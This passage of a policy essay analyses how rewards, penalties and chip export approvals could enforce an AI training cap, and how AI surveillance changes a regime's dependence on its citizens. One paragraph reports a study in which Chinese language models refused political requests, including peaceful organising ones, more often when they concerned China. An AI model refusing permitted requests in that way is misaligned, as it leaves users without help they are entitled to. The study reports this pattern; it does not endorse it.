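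American politicians may also have benefited. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to invest $500 million in a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Democrats called this a major conflict of interest, while the White House denied any conflict. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The aid model assumes that a leader buys concessions her supporters value, but she may also have a private reason to give the reward.

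#### How the United States could withdraw it

Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department acts. The two companies can become American companies or apply to keep their status. This is easier to enforce than a penalty because the US government can end the benefit by doing nothing.

But it is unclear what G42 must do to keep its approval. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found that export lawyers were unsure whether registering in an American state would be enough or whether Americans would have to own most of the company. The deadline might be meant as a security check, as leverage in trade talks or as a way to obtain a stake in G42. The UAE also has leverage, because it invests heavily in American AI companies and Microsoft is a G42 shareholder.

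Saudi Arabia still depends on individual US approvals for chips. Humain said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 chips, about 17 times the number the Commerce Department authorised that day. In October 2026 it announced plans to deploy about 27,000 more in stages, and staged delivery gives the United States repeated chances to refuse.

The restriction on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026 also covers chips already installed abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre may need American permission before it gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 760 H100 chips. At 40 per cent efficiency, those chips could reach MIRI's draft cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days, so the rule would not prevent every run above it. Holland & Knight's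 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also keeps a licence requirement for the UAE, except for approved buyers.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the United States had punished G42 or Humain or revoked either company's access. The companies may have complied, inspectors may have missed a violation, or Washington may have chosen not to act. In 2025, American officials reportedly delayed some Emirati licences to obtain matching investment, which suggests they were willing to use the approvals for purposes other than security.

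The 2025 quota also shows why chips are an awkward reward for accepting a training cap. Even if each chip were no faster than an H100, 35,000 of them could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 hours. A supplier can keep more control by putting the chips in data centres its own companies run. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) announced chip exports worth tens of billions of dollars. According to WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026), up to 200,000 of the 300,000 chips will go to American-owned data centres in Qatar and the rest to a state-owned company.

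### Payment at signing or in instalments

A regime that cheats can lose only the payments it hasn't yet received, and only if someone detects the cheating. The rough condition for compliance omitted both limits by counting the regime's whole reward, R, as certain to be lost.

Suppose a ruling group would gain 10 by cheating, faces an expected penalty of 5, and has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught before the next payment. Other governments offer a reward worth 20, either at signing or in four equal instalments.

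| When the regime considers cheating | Reward still to come | Expected loss from cheating | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After receiving everything at signing | 0 | 5 | No |
| After one instalment | 15 | 12.5 | Yes |
| After two | 10 | 10 | Yes, barely |
| After three | 5 | 7.5 | No |
| After four | 0 | 5 | No |

Instalments work only while enough of the reward remains unpaid. A permanent cap would therefore need payments that never end, or a benefit the regime keeps needing, such as rented computing power. The intervals between instalments also need to be short, because a regime could break the cap before the next one is due. G42's approval, for example, lasts about nine months, long enough to finish a three-month training run and start two more.

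Holding back most of the reward until the end would deter cheating for longer, but the regime would have to trust the payer. North Korea was supposed to dismantle its old reactors as the new ones it had been promised neared completion, but the new ones were never finished. A neutral country could hold the money and release part of it after each inspection, though this would be harder to do with diplomatic recognition or a promise not to attack.

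### Paying the population directly

Foreign governments could try to pay citizens instead of their rulers. Kazakhstan offers a small precedent. In 2007 the United States, Switzerland and Kazakhstan agreed to put $84 million, frozen in a bribery case, into an independent foundation called BOTA. Under World Bank supervision, it paid poor families and funded scholarships, reaching about 200,000 people before it closed in 2014. The Kazakh government had consented, and the sum was only about $5 per citizen.

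Paying everyone in China $100 a year would cost about $140 billion, roughly twice what the United States spent on all foreign aid in 2023, and might do little to make the government comply. If the ruling group numbered 140,000 people, they would receive only $14 million in total. The payments could influence the regime if citizens would blame their leaders for losing them, but a government that controls the news could blame foreigners instead. The government could also capture part of the money by raising taxes or cutting its own spending.

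A more practical approach would separate rewards for elites from rewards for citizens. The political scientist Hillary Corwin cites evidence that donors who object to abuses cut the aid that benefits elites but keep aid for vulnerable people, though they are more lenient with governments that are useful to them. An AI agreement could similarly make a state company's chip supply depend on compliance, while clinics and schools kept access to foreign AI models even after a breach. Citizens would then not be punished for their rulers' cheating. But the regime would still have to let the services in, and a Chinese doctor could use an American model only if Beijing's internet controls allowed it.

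## How AI changes a regime's dependence on its citizens

Payments and penalties that reach ordinary citizens influence a regime only if it needs something from them. Most governments need workers to tax and soldiers and police who obey, and democratic governments also need votes. The US federal government raises more than four-fifths of its revenue from taxes on individuals' incomes and wages. China gets less than a tenth of its tax revenue from personal income tax, but its taxes on goods and companies also depend on people working and spending.

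AI could make a government less dependent on its citizens for taxes and for the use of force. The government could tax the owners of the machines instead of the workers they replaced. It might also need fewer people willing to use force, because drones would not mutiny as soldiers did in Petrograd in 1917 after their officers had ordered them to fire on crowds. The Tsar abdicated within days of that mutiny. In an abstract carried by The Living Library, the political scientist Steven Feldstein says that one of AI's main advantages for autocrats is that it reduces problems with the loyalty of their own agents. In the terms of selectorate theory, the winning coalition could shrink from thousands of officers to a few people who control the machines, and a leader with so few supporters to satisfy has less reason to provide public goods.

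### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine developed this argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from 2025. They start from the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by taxes has a reason to build schools, because educated people earn more, while one funded by oil needs to invest only enough to get the oil to a port. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, but nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

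Drago and Laine expect AI that can replace most workers to have the same effect on governments and companies. They think it could be worse than oil, which eventually runs out and still needs people to extract it, guard it and administer the revenue. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

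Norway is also an exception to the curse. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Oman is a more surprising exception because it is an autocracy. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths there fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births. In Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine quote this comparison from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that oil-rich rulers provide welfare when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect citizens for long, since AI could help a ruler find plotters early and defeat an uprising with drones.

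### Whether the comparison with oil holds

Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that it does. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own earlier histories, in many cases from before they had oil, and found no such effect. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm began around 1980, after governments had taken over oil industries whose profits had previously gone largely to foreign companies.

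If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who owns the AI companies. Profits that stay with private American labs would not free the US government from its dependence on taxpayers unless it taxed the labs heavily or took them over. The oil comparison would fit a company like Humain better, because the Saudi state already owns it.

AI also differs from oil in ways that could help citizens. As long as AI makes workers more productive without replacing them, it makes them more valuable to the government as taxpayers. Many people can also run an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published its parameters. A dissident could use such a model to translate documents or plan a campaign, work that once required an organisation.

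How much AI helps citizens depends on which requests the models will fulfil. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave political requests to ten language models from China, the United States and the open-weight community, changing only the country each request concerned. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the country was China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the purpose was to support the government peacefully. This matches earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism.

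The pattern appeared in open-weight models too, so users outside China may also encounter it. But the models that refused most often were not the hardest to trick, and a determined activist could try another model. Liu and colleagues caution that their design can't show whether Chinese regulation caused the refusals, because the models differ in training data and other ways.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

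In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that AI helps a regime control its population. They searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people. They measured unrest using 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They then compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, in each quarter.

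Local unrest led Chinese security agencies to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' AI contracts rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the calculation using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

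It was harder to find out whether the technology worked. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at weather that usually goes with unrest, and found that it had a smaller effect where the police already owned more AI. An extra standard deviation of AI reduced the effect by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have brought four more incidents brought three. Adding AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect either, which makes it less likely that the result is explained by better government in the prefectures with more police AI.

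The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of its first security contract after local unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, a rise of nearly 50 per cent. Many of these were for commercial customers. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting. A regime whose security contracts help its companies in this way would have an economic reason, as well as a political one, to resist limits on surveillance AI.

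The finding about unrest is less certain than the one about purchases. In two of the four versions of the main calculation, it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than researchers usually require. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats such as boycotts. Censorship may have hidden some incidents, although the results were similar for all three types. The police chose where to buy AI, so the comparison is not a true experiment. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and their data end before the police could have used today's language models.

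### How repression spoils the data

The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression makes it harder for AI to work out what people think, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* He calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". Censorship software learns from what people write, but people who fear punishment avoid writing what the censor most needs to recognise. In *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey of 523 Chinese social media users, 90.4 per cent said they censored themselves at least a little. Software trained on hardly any calls for a strike may not recognise them when thousands of people post them.

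Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes a test by Yang that used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a Chinese company's system for rating how politically sensitive a post is. The AI was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, and the drop was larger during crises, when people said more of what they thought. Giving the AI more Weibo posts barely helped, but giving it Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could write more freely, helped a good deal.

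Yang's findings and those of Beraja and colleagues can both be right, because citizens can hide their opinions more easily than their faces. Yang's experiment shows that repression can make censorship software worse, but not that the software fails often enough to endanger the government. The Twitter result also suggests that the problem may be shrinking, because modern language models learn from text from all over the world, including much that nobody in China could safely publish.

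### The errors an autocrat has to choose between

Better data would not remove every error. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that any system for predicting dissent forces a ruler to choose between two kinds of mistake. A system that flags people on slight evidence catches more opponents but also many innocent people, whose treatment creates new grievances, while one that requires strong evidence misses real opponents.

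As with lie detector tests for researchers, most of the people flagged would be innocent, because active opponents are rare. In one of their examples, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It should catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

innocent people. The police must then investigate a thousand people for every threat they find, or else ignore the system.

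Greater accuracy would change this arithmetic, although Anastasopoulos and Lian say no amount of computing power can. At 99.99 per cent accuracy, the same system would flag about 100 innocent people. Adding a second check that was also 99 per cent accurate, but made different mistakes, would have the same effect. Language models could make second checks cheap by reading each suspect's messages, a job that once needed an analyst. Their stronger point is that people adapt by using code words, leaving their phones at home and talking in person, so a system that was accurate last year may not be accurate now.

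The ruler's choice also depends on how much he needs the people he wrongly accuses. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a surveillance system used in Xinjiang, flags certain behaviour as a sign of instability, and the authorities have sometimes acted on uncertain predictions. A government that detains 10,000 innocent workers loses their output and taxes and angers their families. It would lose much less if machines did the work. So if governments come to depend less on their citizens, as Drago and Laine predict, the limit that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe could weaken.

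Their cases show that surveillance can fail badly. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest, and the scandal made people trust the codes less. Later that year, protests against Covid controls spread to several Chinese cities despite the cameras. Iran installed AI-driven cameras to enforce its dress code for women, but many women kept defying it, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across the country. The government survived by shooting protesters, perhaps more than 30,000 of them, which means it still depended on people willing to fire.

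But control had visibly broken down in these cases. They leave out protests that surveillance prevented, so they can't show how often surveillance works. The fall of about a quarter that Beraja and colleagues measured is a better guide to the average effect, at least for facial recognition in the 2010s.

Research on newer systems mostly describes how governments use them. *The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, draws on Chinese procurement documents, job advertisements and tests of language models. It reports that the Chinese Communist Party uses language models and other AI to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. This is good evidence that the government wants these tools, but the report doesn't measure how much protest they prevent.

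### What less dependence would do to enforcement

Automation could make a violation harder to detect by reducing the number of people who know about it. If each insider has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting, as in the earlier calculation, a ruling group that would gain 10 by cheating and lose 20 if exposed complies only if the violation would involve at least 139 insiders. Using AI to reduce a secret project from 200 people to 100 would therefore make cheating worthwhile for the group.

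AI also dramatically reduces the labour needed to watch a population, as *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired significantly fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition. Each officer they didn't hire is one fewer person who might warn a dissident or refuse an order. The AI systems in a secret lab could in principle raise the alarm, but the lab would have a strong incentive to train them not to. The systems' records could still help inspectors who managed to obtain them.

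A regime that depended less on its citizens would also be hurt less by penalties that fell on them. Iraq's government distributed food rations under the embargo, presumably in part because hungry people might have rebelled and could not have worked. A government that feared its people less and didn't need their taxes could let them go hungry. Broad sanctions would then be crueller as well as less effective.

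The regime would still need chips, electricity and perhaps foreign customers for its AI. Penalties aimed at computing power could therefore become more effective as broad sanctions became less effective, until the country could make enough good chips itself.

A regime would also gain more from cheating. Today a forbidden model might offer it better weapons or a commercial lead. A model that could also replace unreliable officers and unhappy taxpayers would help the regime stay in power, which most rulers value above almost everything.

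The table puts illustrative numbers on these changes, using the rough condition for compliance with a penalty of 100 and no reward.

| Situation | Chance of punishment | Share of the penalty the rulers feel | Expected penalty | Gain from cheating | Does the regime comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.6 | 0.2 | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| Fewer insiders | 0.45 | 0.2 | 9 | 10 | No |
| Less need for citizens | 0.6 | 0.15 | 9 | 10 | No |
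| More valuable forbidden system | 0.6 | 0.2 | 12 | 13 | No |
| All three changes | 0.45 | 0.15 | 6.75 | 13 | No |
| All three, with much better monitoring from outside | 0.9 | 0.15 | 13.5 | 13 | Yes, barely |

Each of the three changes is fairly small, but any one of them is enough to make this regime cheat. The changes also reinforce one another, and with all three the expected penalty is only about half the gain from cheating.

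### Whether AI could help the inspectors

The last row of the table depends on AI helping outsiders as much as it helps the regime. Language models could sort thousands of tips, translate company records and compare satellite images of building sites. A model might even examine a lab's code inside a sealed computer, so that inspectors would learn only whether the lab had broken the rules. But both governments would have to trust that model, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

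Foreign inspectors have far fewer places to search than a secret police force does. Suppose a country has 2,000 large data centres and two of them are being used to break an agreement. A system that is 99 per cent accurate would probably flag both, along with about 20 others by mistake. Inspectors could visit all 22, which is close to the 20 challenge inspections a year that MIRI's draft agreement would allow in each country. A mistaken visit to a data centre also does much less harm than a mistaken arrest.

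People running a forbidden project would adapt, just as dissidents do, and could use AI to make their work look like permitted work. They could also overwhelm inspectors with forged documents and false tips. Cheaper analysis helps inspectors most when they control the source of the data, as they do with satellite images or their own sensors, and less when a regime supplies the records.

### Promises that may not survive a shift in power

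A regime that still needs its citizens might accept an AI agreement today that protects whistleblowers and gives the public a share of the benefits. If the regime needs its citizens less in ten years, it will have less reason to keep those terms, and everyone can foresee this. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Two sides may both prefer a bargain to a fight and still fail to agree, because one of them will later be strong enough to break the bargain.

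James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) how a shift in power can cause a preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one that can't credibly commit to restraint. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several apparently different causes of war involve this same inability to commit. The danger comes from shifts in power that are large and rapid compared with what the two sides would save by not fighting.

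The same logic applies inside a country. Suppose a regime and its citizens have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. If the citizens revolt now, they have a 60 per cent chance of winning and taking everything in both years, and the fighting costs each side 10. A revolt is therefore worth

0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110

to the citizens and 70 to the regime. Dividing the 200 units peacefully, with 120 for the citizens and 80 for the regime, would be better for both.

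Now suppose that next year AI will cut the citizens' chance of winning a revolt to 10 per cent. A revolt next year would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0, so the regime would have no reason to give them anything then. Even if the regime handed over all 100 units this year, the citizens would do better by revolting now. If their chance fell only to 40 per cent, a revolt next year would still be worth 30. They could then expect up to 130 without fighting, 100 this year and 30 next year, so a peaceful bargain would be possible.

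The model explains why promises fail better than it predicts when revolutions happen, because real citizens can't decide to revolt as if they were one person, especially under close surveillance. Most populations would more likely lose their bargaining power gradually, without ever reaching an obvious moment to resist.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that western European elites gave more people the vote in the nineteenth century because a promise of future redistribution would not have been credible. The vote gave people power that would outlast the temporary threat of revolution. By the same reasoning, a law that gives citizens a lasting veto over military AI would be worth more than a promise to consult them. The veto would still depend on courts and elections that a much stronger government might be able to ignore.

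Rival governments have a similar problem. If China expected the United States to be two years ahead in AI by 2030, it might doubt that Washington would keep respecting a training cap, and Washington would have the same doubt if it expected China to overtake it. Each might then cheat early or refuse to sign, even though both would prefer a lasting cap. A government that counts on the other country's voters, scientists or dissidents to expose violations also has to consider whether they will still be able to in ten years.

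Negotiators can reduce the problem by putting enforcement in place early, so that less depends on a regime's later goodwill. Chips that need approval from both governments to run a large training job would restrain a regime even after its interests had changed, if engineers could make them secure. Foreign inspectors already working in a data centre are harder to exclude quietly than inspectors who have yet to arrive. A promise to negotiate these measures later would offer little protection, because by then the stronger side might not want them.

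A cap on AI training could also slow the shift in power from citizens to governments. If it kept governments from building systems that could replace workers and soldiers, citizens would keep some of the influence that helps enforce the cap. But the cap would have to be in place before those systems existed.
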